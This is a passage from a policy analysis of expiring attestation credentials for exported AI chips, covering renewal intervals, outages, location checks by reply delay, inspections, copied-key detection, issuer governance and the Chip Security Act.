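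Staffing may limit how often chips can renew more than server capacity does. If one renewal in 10,000 needed staff review, 10 million chips would produce 1,000 cases a week with weekly renewal and 168,000 a week with hourly renewal.

Suppose smugglers divert 8,000 chips, in 1,000 servers with eight chips each. The table shows their continued standing in chip-days. One chip-day means verifiers still accept one chip's attestations for one day. The figures use average exposure and assume no grace period and no credentials in reserve.

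| Validity period | Chip-days after the issuer finds out | Total if detection takes 5 days | Total if detection takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 240,000 | 280,000 | 1,680,000 |
| 7 days | 28,000 | 68,000 | 1,468,000 |
| 1 day | 4,000 | 44,000 | 1,444,000 |

If detection takes five days, replacing 60-day credentials with weekly ones cuts the average total time for detection and credential expiry by about three-quarters. Moving from weekly to daily credentials cuts the remaining time by another third. If detection takes 180 days, the same two changes cut the time by 13% and less than 2%, respectively.

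### When detection takes months

A delay of months is realistic. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an indictment over servers made by the American company Super Micro. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that inspectors saw nonworking dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, a recording from 18 December shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a US government inspection. If both inspections concerned the same equipment, the deception lasted at least three and a half months. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges against three people, and since then the broker has pleaded guilty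 and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

Frequent renewal could shorten D itself if each renewal gave the issuer a new chance to notice the diversion. Suppose that each renewal exposes a diverted chip with probability p. The first renewal comes T/2 after the diversion on average, and the issuer needs 1/p − 1 further renewals on average to catch the chip. If it refuses renewal just as the old credential expires, the average exposure is

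W = T(1/p − ½)

With p at one in ten, this is 570 days for 60-day credentials, 66.5 days for weekly ones and 9.5 days for daily ones.

These figures assume that each check is independent of the last. But a forged delivery record that passes on Monday will probably pass on Tuesday, and asking for the same record every day would achieve little. So how often the issuer receives new evidence matters more than how often it signs a credential.

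### Outages, repairs and shipping

The main argument for longer periods is that issuers sometimes fail. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of the certificates linking its new roots to its old ones lacked a required field (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). The stoppage lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC (Pingoru, *Let's Encrypt incident*, 2026). If AI chips had depended on that service for hourly credentials, and had collected them no more than an hour ahead, every chip's credential would have expired by 20:00. Chips with weekly credentials could have tried again later that evening.

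To survive an outage of length L, a chip has to collect its next credential at least L before the current one expires, or verifiers have to allow a grace period of L. Either method adds L to the exposure, the time a bad chip is still accepted after discovery. With two days of outage protection, exposure averages 5.5 days for weekly renewal, 2.5 days for daily renewal and just over two days for hourly renewal. Making the renewal interval T much shorter than L therefore reduces exposure too little to be worth the trouble.

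The owner's equipment can fail too. According to *Certainly*, djeffery's incident report on the web certificate issuer of that name, the issuer's own test sites presented expired certificates for 23 days in June 2026. A software update had broken automatic renewal, and a badly configured monitor had suppressed the warning.

CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* examined 316.6 million web certificates that expired in May 2026 and found that owners of 1.2% renewed late, obtaining a matching replacement only in the five days after expiry. The late-renewal rate was 6.0% for certificates lasting about a year but 0.4% for those lasting 90 to 100 days, probably because owners of shorter-lived certificates are more likely to automate renewal. The study found no matching replacement for 27.7% of the certificates, many of which may have been renewed with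 a changed list of domain names.

Even a 0.4% lapse rate would be too high for weekly renewal. At that rate, 40,000 of ten million chips would lapse every week, and each chip would lapse about once every five years. Operators of AI data centres would need better automation than the average website has, with alarms that go off well before the deadline.

**Repairs and shipping** also interrupt renewal. A server that spends three weeks in a workshop misses three weekly renewals, even though nothing suspicious has happened. This does no harm while the server is switched off, so T doesn't have to cover the longest repair. But the owner needs a quick way to restore the server's standing afterwards, for example by telling the issuer about the repair in advance. With 60-day credentials, most servers would return from repair without missing a renewal, but a smuggled server could also cross an ocean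 without missing one, so the issuer would lose a useful warning.

### Clusters with no internet connection

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes usage licenses, which are signed allowances of computation without which a chip is designed to stop. Owners of chips with no internet connection would collect the chips' ID numbers, send them to the regulator by email or through a website, and load the licenses that came back. An operator could carry attestation credentials in much the same way:

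1. The issuer publishes a new nonce, and the operator brings it into the cluster on a memory stick.
2. Each chip signs a request containing the nonce, its enrollment number and the blinded value for the issuer to sign. A server inside the cluster gathers the requests into one file.
3. The operator takes the file out and sends it to the issuer. The issuer checks each request, leaves out any chip it has marked for refusal and signs the rest.
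4. The operator brings the signatures back, and each chip removes its own blinding factor.

The nonce proves only that the chips signed their requests after the issuer published it. If the round trip takes four days, the evidence may be four days old when the credentials arrive.

Sending the file out is probably the harder part for a secret site. Its security staff would want to inspect anything that leaves, but a blinded value looks like a random number, so compromised firmware could hide stolen data in one without an inspector easily noticing. Published updates and activation codes avoid this problem because files only travel into the site.

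An operator who can't make the trip every week might load 13 weekly credentials every quarter. The reserve falls from 12 credentials to none over the quarter, so k averages six. R averages 45.5 days and can reach 91, the same as if each chip had one credential for the whole quarter. To restore weekly control, the issuer can lock the 13 credentials and release activation codes one week at a time. The weekly code file is small enough for a receive-only satellite link, which would spare the operator the trip.

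Weekly renewal may not be worth the effort for an isolated cluster. If outsiders check the cluster's attestations only when inspectors visit twice a year, a credential that expires between visits has no effect until the next visit. Frequent renewal matters mainly if the chips need a current credential or license to run.

### Credentials in reserve

Holding a few credentials in reserve is convenient for owners, but it undoes most of the benefit of a short validity period. If each of the 8,000 diverted chips held three weekly credentials in advance, they would stay credentialed for an average of 24.5 days after the issuer learned of the diversion. That is 196,000 chip-days, compared with 240,000 for 60-day credentials. If credentials are dated, the issuer can limit the problem by refusing to issue them more than one period ahead.

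Usage licenses are harder to control because they need not have a date. Petrie's licenses count clock cycles, the steps that pace a chip's work. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run a chip at two billion cycles a second for about six days. An owner who obtains a license every six days but runs the chip only half the time will have saved about six months of running time after a year. If the regulator then stops issuing licenses, the chip can keep working until the saved ones are used up.

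Petrie suggests that regulators could require a chip to attest that it has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. This is fairly simple to check in his design because licenses have ascending ID numbers, and a chip accepts only a license numbered higher than any it has used. If the regulator has issued licenses up to 42 and the chip attests that it has used 40, the chip has at most two left to use. The regulator can wait until the chip uses another before sending license 43.

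With this rule, an honest owner can keep an agreed reserve against outages, and the regulator knows how large it is. If the limit is one unopened license, a chip can run for at most about 12 days after the regulator stops sending it licenses. Those days may not be consecutive, since a chip that is switched off does not use up an unopened license. The proof also depends on the chip's attestation key, so an owner who extracted the key could falsely report that the chip had used its licenses.

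Petrie would let regulators choose how many licenses to issue at once, balancing the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. The limited secure memory on some chips may also lead regulators to issue larger licenses less often.

### The experience of websites

The web has been shortening certificate lifetimes for years. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, at first allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records the decision to cut it to 47 days by March 2029. Of the 30 issuers that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, lists the steps:

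| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Two of the ballot's reasons also apply to AI chips. A certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it, and becomes less reliable as circumstances change. Revocation depends on several parties acting in time, whereas the ballot calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

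Let's Encrypt plans to stay ahead of these limits. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets the next reduction, to 45 days, for 16 February 2028, and advises websites to renew about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime. On that schedule, a chip would replace a weekly credential two and a third days before it expires.

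Much shorter lifetimes are possible but unpopular so far. McPherrin says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make its six-day certificates the default, because some subscribers have not fully automated renewal or are uncomfortable with such a short lifetime. In the CertObserver data, certificates lasting up to seven days made up 1.9% of those that expired in May 2026. The share of websites using them must be smaller, since a site with six-day certificates uses several a month.

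AI data centres could probably adopt weekly renewal sooner than websites in general, because they have fewer owners and more technical staff. But if only one government-approved issuer can renew a chip, the chip's owner can't switch to another when that issuer fails, as a website's owner can. This is a reason to allow more time for outages.

Web issuers also limit how old their evidence can be. Let's Encrypt currently accepts a website's proof of domain control for 30 days, so the evidence behind a 90-day certificate can be 120 days old when the certificate expires. The reuse period will fall to ten days in 2027 and seven hours in 2028. Chip credentials would need a similar rule. If an issuer checks a chip's location once every 91 days and renews its credential weekly, verifiers may rely on evidence up to 98 days old, even though the credential itself is recent.

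### Weekly renewal with an emergency list

Weekly renewal seems a reasonable starting point for chips with an internet connection. Daily renewal would shorten the average wait between a decision to revoke and the credential's expiry by only three days, and it would give the issuer seven times as many records. A short revocation list could cover cases that can't wait for the next renewal.

Camenisch and colleagues suggest such a combination for Belgium's electronic identity cards. They say 2.25 million cards are issued and 375,000 revoked each year. The issuer could make each credential valid for one day and use an accumulator, the compact record of permitted credentials described earlier, for immediate revocation. Cardholders would have to process about 1,000 revocation updates a day, and verifiers could skip the accumulator check for less critical uses. The estimate of daily updates may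 be too high, because Lueks and colleagues give 375,000 as roughly the length of the whole revocation list, not the number added each year.

Renewing every hour would not be a good substitute for the list. Camenisch and colleagues ruled out hourly epochs for their scheme. Current hardware could probably handle them, but nearly all the work would be for chips that nobody wanted to revoke.

Expiry keeps the emergency list short, because the issuer can remove a chip from it once the chip's last credential has expired. If the issuer added 20 chips a day, a list for weekly credentials would grow to 140 entries by Sunday night and then restart from zero. With 60-day credentials, it could reach 1,200.

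The issuer should probably reserve the revocation list for stolen keys. One entry can disable every software copy of a chip if the issuer or an escrow agent has the value needed to revoke the chip's key.

Adding all 8,000 diverted chips to the revocation list would bring less benefit. It would save an average of 28,000 chip-days, or about 2% of the total if detection had taken 180 days. But every honest chip might then have to prove that it was not among 8,000 entries each time it attested, and a list of 1,000 entries already makes some quantum-resistant signatures very slow. The diverted chips' credentials can instead be left to expire.

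## What can an exporter or regulator check before renewing?

A diverted chip's credential expires only if the issuer stops renewing it, and the issuer needs a reason to stop. A smuggled chip with its identity key intact can sign a renewal request in Shenzhen just as it did in Singapore. Unless some other check exposes the move, the issuer will renew the credential every week for as long as the chip works.

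In the earlier example, the smuggled server continued to be accepted for nine and a half days after its sale. If the issuer had measured the server's location before renewing its credential that first Sunday, it could have refused to renew it, and the credential would have expired at midnight, two and a half days after the sale.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check compliance with export controls. They suggest that inspection reports could help decide whether to renew export licenses. An issuer could use the same evidence to decide whether to renew credentials.

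### Firmware, documents and declarations

Firmware is the easiest thing to check, because the chip can include signed measurements of it in every renewal request. These show that the chip was running approved firmware at that moment, but they don't show where the chip is or who is using it. If the owner has extracted the chip's identity key, software outside the chip can sign whatever measurements the issuer expects.

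An ownership record shows who should have the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre, using invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind obscure company structures. Tracing every chip would not be feasible, because many pass through a distributor and then one of numerous small resellers around the world. Software could compare the records every week, but they would change only when somebody sold or moved a chip.

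The buyer's line of business can be a clue to smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An issuer could have asked why the company needed so many, but drug companies do use AI, so a plausible answer might have satisfied the issuer.

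An operator can also sign a declaration that all its chips are accounted for. If the declaration is false, prosecutors can charge whoever signed it. Some data centres with advance US approval to receive chips already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Asking for declarations more often adds little, because a dishonest operator can sign a false one every week as easily as twice a year.

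### Measuring location by reply delay

An issuer can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

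d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A reply that reaches Singapore within 2 milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply by fibre, and at least 17 even at the full speed of light. A smuggler could leave a computer in Singapore to receive the nonce, but without the chip's key the computer would have to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

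Network congestion can delay a reply but can't make it arrive too soon, so the landmark can send many nonces and use the fastest reply. The time the chip takes to sign also counts towards the delay, and each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the area where the chip might be. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but it is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

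A chip's location can still be faked. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a smuggler could send traffic by a roundabout route to make the location unclear. An issuer of expiring credentials can treat an unclear result as missing evidence and not renew. A smuggler could also lease a private fibre line that is faster than the ordinary internet, which would deceive an issuer that estimates distances from typical internet speeds. If typical traffic covers only 60 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, the issuer might assume that a 5-millisecond reply came from within 300 kilometres, when a chip on a direct line could be 500 kilometres away. Using the physical limit on signal speed avoids this mistake but requires more landmarks, because each one then rules out less territory.

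Key extraction defeats this method. If an accomplice near the landmark has a copy of the chip's key, the accomplice's computer can reply within a millisecond while the chip is in another country. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Renewal suits this approach because the issuer only has to compare a fingerprint with the one on file for that chip, not find a match among a million. But if a million chips renewed weekly and the test wrongly rejected one genuine chip in a thousand, it would still make 1,000 mistakes a week.

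Reply delay also can't be used to locate a chip in a crate, because the chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Clusters with no internet connection can't reply to a landmark either. Their machines might instead confirm that their usual neighbours are still present, an approach described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A smuggler would have to move the whole group of machines to pass this check, which someone diverting a complete order would do anyway.

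The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks, which would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year for a million chips. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It finds that the best approach is a centralized system of reply-delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks. A companion analysis by CSET finds the measurements more cost-effective than inspections.

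NVIDIA is starting to use the method on a large scale. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and assesses location from server data and reply delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will take effect.

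Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. An issuer concerned about remote users would also need evidence from the cloud company about its customers.

### Inspections and the staged servers

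Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections among the best methods. Inspectors visit the data centre, compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the export records, and take photographs marked with the time and place. This is slow and expensive, so the paper recommends it mainly for high-risk exports.

The Super Micro indictment, described earlier, shows how even a visit can produce false evidence. It alleges that nonworking dummies with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the smuggled servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If so, the serial numbers could match because someone had moved or copied the stickers, even though the real servers were gone.

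Expiring credentials alone would not have solved this problem. Suppose the real servers had needed weekly renewal, and the issuer had relied on the inspection as its evidence of location. The inspectors would have reported that every server was present. The real servers, in China and still holding their keys, would have signed valid requests, and the issuer would have renewed all their credentials.

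Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can check them on arrival. They also advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering and test whether equipment works. For confirmation, the paper suggests a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip attests to its identity. An inspector could connect a laptop to the server and send it a nonce to sign. An empty replica would have no key to sign it with. A better replica might contain a hidden modem that passed the nonce to the real server in China, so the inspector should unplug the server's network cables and time the reply.

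Inspections are also more useful when owners can't predict them. Rehman objects that a law requiring only "periodic" inspections would let owners move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Random timing is especially important with expiring credentials, because an owner who knew that inspections always came just before re-enrollment could borrow suitable servers for the day.

Video inspections cost less and can take place more often. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct a staff member who carries a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre. To make faking harder, the auditor can ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. A genuine video could still show a replica, so the auditor should ask for a signed nonce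 here as well.

Inspections of declared sites can also miss what the owner never declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and the agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, a chip inspector who finds 4,000 genuine chips at the declared site learns nothing about another 1,000 that the owner left undeclared. The issuer therefore needs a separate record of how many chips the owner bought.

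### Asking for a chip back

A regulator can check a chip without a site visit by asking the owner to send it in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Staff verify the chip and return it, and the regulator could lend a replacement in the meantime.

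How many requests the regulator needs depends on how much the owner has diverted. If a fraction f of the fleet is missing, the probability that n random requests all select chips that are still there is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Return requests are likely to expose a large diversion but can easily miss a small one. Suppose an owner has diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. With 44 requests, the regulator has a 99% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If the owner has diverted only one server with eight chips, that chance falls to about 3.5%.

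Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so 44 requests a year would nearly double the number it has to remove. The requests would still average fewer than one a week, though removing one GPU may mean shutting down a server with seven others.

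An owner could cheat the inspection by sending a replica or putting the requested serial number on another chip. Embassy staff could detect this by powering on the chip and requesting an attestation, but they would need a compatible server and some training. The two main studies disagree about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate their value as high, while CSET considers them less robust than measuring reply delay.

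### From evidence to a decision

The issuer can set a maximum age for each kind of evidence and renew only if all of it is within those limits, since requiring every check before every weekly renewal would be impractical. The effectiveness ratings in this table come from Avellar and Grunewald, while the intervals are suggestions.

| Evidence | Rated effectiveness | Reasonable interval |
|---|---|---|
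| Firmware measurements | Not rated | Every renewal |
| Reply delay | High | Every renewal, at random times |
| Operator's declaration | Not rated | Every three months |
| Export documents | Low | At each sale or move |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Every three months at high-risk sites |
| On-site inspection | High | Once a year at high-risk sites, unannounced |
| Return request | High | A few random chips at a time, throughout the year |

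A failed check should not always lead to refusing renewal. Suppose that 1,000 of a million chips are in the wrong place, and that a weekly check catches half of them but also flags one honest chip in a thousand. In the first week it flags 500 diverted chips and 999 honest ones, so two-thirds of the alarms are false. The issuer would do better to repeat the check, then ask the operator for a video walkthrough, and send an inspector if doubts remain. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination of cheap continuous checks and more expensive follow-up.

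The issuer also has to decide whether to renew the credential during the investigation. It could renew for one more week if this is the chip's first failed check and the owner has a good record, but decline if several chips from one site have failed together. Waiting risks little when the alarm concerns one chip, but much more when a whole shipment is involved.

### How copied keys reveal themselves

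Most of these checks are reliable only if no two devices share an identity key. The issuer can test this by giving the chip a random one-time token at each renewal and requiring the chip to return it at the next renewal.

1. The chip renews on Sunday and receives token 17.
2. An attacker extracts the chip's key, copies token 17 as well, and installs both in another machine.
3. The following Sunday, the attacker's machine renews first. The issuer accepts token 17, marks it as used and gives the machine token 18.
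4. The real chip then tries to renew with token 17. The issuer sees that somebody has already used it.

If both holders renew every week, the collision appears at the first renewal after the copying. The issuer can't tell from the tokens which holder is the real chip, since the copy may have renewed first. The issuer should refuse both and require re-enrollment, with a physical inspection if the chip is valuable enough. A chip that lost its connection before receiving token 18 would also present token 17 again, but the stored replies described earlier handle that case.

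Tokens work best against attackers who don't cooperate with each other. Someone who sold a stolen key to 20 buyers, as traders do with Android keys, would soon cause collisions. But an owner who extracted the key from his own chip could avoid them by having one machine renew and share the new credential with the others, or by switching off the original chip and letting a single copy take its place.

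Location measurements can catch some copied keys. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a response signed with a key within 2 milliseconds, and one in Frankfurt receives a response signed with the same key within 2 milliseconds a minute later, two devices must hold that key. An owner who routes every request to a single copy would avoid detection, so protecting the key inside the chip matters more than detecting copies afterwards.

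### Who should issue the credentials?

A chip designer such as NVIDIA is well placed to be the issuer because it has records of the factory keys, knows which firmware versions are safe and already operates a monitoring service. But every refusal may upset a customer, and strict checks could drive buyers to a competitor. The designer might also prefer not to know too much about where its chips go. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US rules, NVIDIA and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert it. Official guidance forbids companies from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but a company that collected location evidence every week would have far more knowledge to answer for.

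The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, has no chips to sell and has legal authority to investigate. Its main problem is capacity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. At the false-alarm rate above, BIS would have to investigate about 1,000 honest chips a week. Foreign owners may also be less willing to send regular reports to a US government agency than to a private body.

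An **accredited third party** could have more staff than BIS and less interest in sales than a chip designer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that report results, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. No system for accrediting such bodies exists yet.

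Third parties can also have conflicts of interest. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, which is about the issuers of digital certificates, notes that auditors are paid by the company they audit and often sample evidence that it supplies. A chip owner that could choose its auditor would have reason to choose a lenient one. BIS could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on every exported chip.

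The chip designer could confirm that the hardware is genuine and the firmware acceptable, the third party could check location and handle renewals, and BIS could set the rules and decide hard cases. This division would keep routine decisions away from the companies that profit from sales without requiring BIS to process every request.

### Protecting the issuer's key

Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could create credentials for any chip with any expiry date, so refusing renewal would no longer exclude anyone. Anonymous credentials make the theft harder to notice because verifiers can't tell which chip produced an attestation, so the issuer can't check it against a list of approved renewals.

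Splitting the key between two bodies reduces the risk. In the RSA version of the blind signature described earlier, the chip sends a blinded value x = m · bᵉ and needs xᵈ in return. A trusted setup process can divide the secret d into two parts, with d = d₁ + d₂, and then delete the original. The third party returns x^d₁, BIS returns x^d₂, and the chip multiplies them:

x^d₁ · x^d₂ = x^(d₁+d₂) = x^d

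The chip removes the blinding factor as before. Verifiers still use one ordinary public key and don't need to know that two bodies took part. A thief would have to steal both parts, and a corrupt employee at either body could not issue credentials alone.

Requiring two signatures makes outages more common. If each body's service is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other, renewal fails about 2% of the time. If there were three bodies and any two could sign, renewal would fail only about 0.03% of the time, but two bodies could then renew a chip that the third wanted to refuse.

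The issuer can also use a new signing key each week. If it creates each key shortly before the week begins and keeps the master key that certifies the weekly keys offline, someone who steals a weekly key can forge credentials only for that week. After a theft, the issuer would publish a replacement key and ask every honest chip to renew again. A million chips could do this in six hours at about 46 requests a second. Verifiers would also have to learn promptly that the old key was no longer valid.

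### Appealing a refusal

An owner who loses a credential because of a faulty measurement needs a quick way to correct the mistake. The issuer should at least tell the owner which check failed, without revealing enough to teach a smuggler how to pass it. A live video walkthrough within two days, followed by a nonce signed by the chip, would settle many honest cases. Someone other than the original decision-maker should review the rest.

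Renewing credentials throughout an appeal would protect honest owners but reward delay. If the owner of 8,000 diverted chips could keep them credentialed during a 30-day appeal, verifiers would accept them for another 30 days, or 240,000 chip-days in total. A reasonable compromise is to renew during the appeal only if the owner promptly allows an inspection.

Owners in the United States may find it difficult to appeal to a court. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. That version would apply section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to decisions about chip security. Section 1762 largely exempts export-control decisions from the general law on administrative procedure, including its provisions for judicial review. An owner might still be able to appeal within the agency, but the rules for accredited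 issuers would probably have to provide for any independent review.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Like the March version quoted earlier, Huizenga's text, dated 28 June 2026, would require a reliable way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for, by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable, with proof of continuous secure control
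- measurements of reply delay from a trusted landmark
- other mechanisms that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

Expiring credentials are not on the list. The Secretary could accept them under the last category, but only if good evidence supported each renewal, because a credential alone doesn't show where a chip is. More simply, an issuer could require one of the listed mechanisms before renewing. The text would not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes for location checks, or any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning.

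The Secretary would have a year from enactment to issue a final rule. That rule may include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This threshold is much lower than the one in the original 2025 bill, which, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. A chip that stopped responding to a landmark might not meet that standard, but it could trigger a report under Huizenga's version. A renewal refused for lack of location evidence could probably trigger one too.

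The government's access to data also differs. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, said that under an earlier version, companies would give the government location data only if they found a problem to report. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the information.

Industry groups doubt that the requirements are practical. Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers with several layers of owners and users. NVIDIA objects to building in any way to disable its chips because it says hackers could exploit it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). CSIS asks whether embedded controls would damage foreign trust in American technology.

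NVIDIA may have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, who backs the Act, said the company told him the Act's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report. This is a lawmaker's account of a private conversation, and NVIDIA could consider the requirements feasible but undesirable. Still, the account is consistent with NVIDIA's decision later that month to require location monitoring for some foreign customers.

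The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Act in March 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control measures to the defense bill, and that Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the measures.

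Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but as of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text. According to Faisal's summary, it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, which is consistent with Huizenga's version. It is unclear from the summary whether the final bill keeps the lower threshold for reporting or the Secretary's power to record each chip's location.

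## What happens to a chip when its renewal lapses?

When the smuggled server's last credential expires at midnight on Sunday 14 March, its eight chips keep running as fast as before. The credential serves only as evidence for verifiers, so its expiry changes nothing in the chips' circuits or firmware. The new owner will notice the lapse only when a verifier asks for an attestation and rejects it.

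### Who would ask a smuggled chip for an attestation?

A hospital with patient records to protect would ask for a current credential. A company that licenses out an AI model could go further by encrypting the model and releasing the decryption key only to chips with current credentials. A smuggled server whose credentials had lapsed could not run that model.

The buyers who worry exporters most may never have to show anyone a valid credential. A military laboratory that trains its own models has no customers and controls all the software that communicates with the server, so the lapse does not affect it. A smuggler who rents the server out by the hour could lose the customers who check attestations. If they provide a tenth of his income, he loses at most that tenth, and he can probably find other customers who care only about price.

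NVIDIA is becoming a regular verifier itself. According to the company, its Fleet Intelligence service checks the integrity of each GPU daily or on demand and records a pass or a fail. Once NVIDIA requires neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, as Martin reported it will, a lapsed credential at one of them could be detected within a day. The service can attest only NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not the H100. It also depends on monitoring software that the customer installs, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. At best, NVIDIA would notice that a server had stopped reporting.

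### Five responses to a lapse

If rejection by verifiers is not enough, an exporter can attach further consequences to a lapse.

| Response | What the chip's holder loses | How a smuggler might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers reject the chip | Customers who require attestation | Use the chip privately |
| The issuer reports the lapse to the regulator | Secrecy, if investigators follow it up | Move the chip again |
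| The designer withdraws updates and support | New software, repairs and warranty | Obtain updates through another customer |
| The chip slows down or connects to fewer others | Part of its computing power | Buy more chips, or attack the mechanism |
| The chip halts | All of its computing power | Attack the mechanism |

The first three need no change to the chip. The last two work even if nobody asks for an attestation, but they require a mechanism inside the chip that its owner can't remove.

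A report does little harm to an honest owner who has time to fix the problem first, and Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would allow that time. The earlier estimate that 40,000 of ten million chips might lapse each week was based on late renewals that would all have fallen within a five-day repair period, so none of those lapses would be reported to the regulator.

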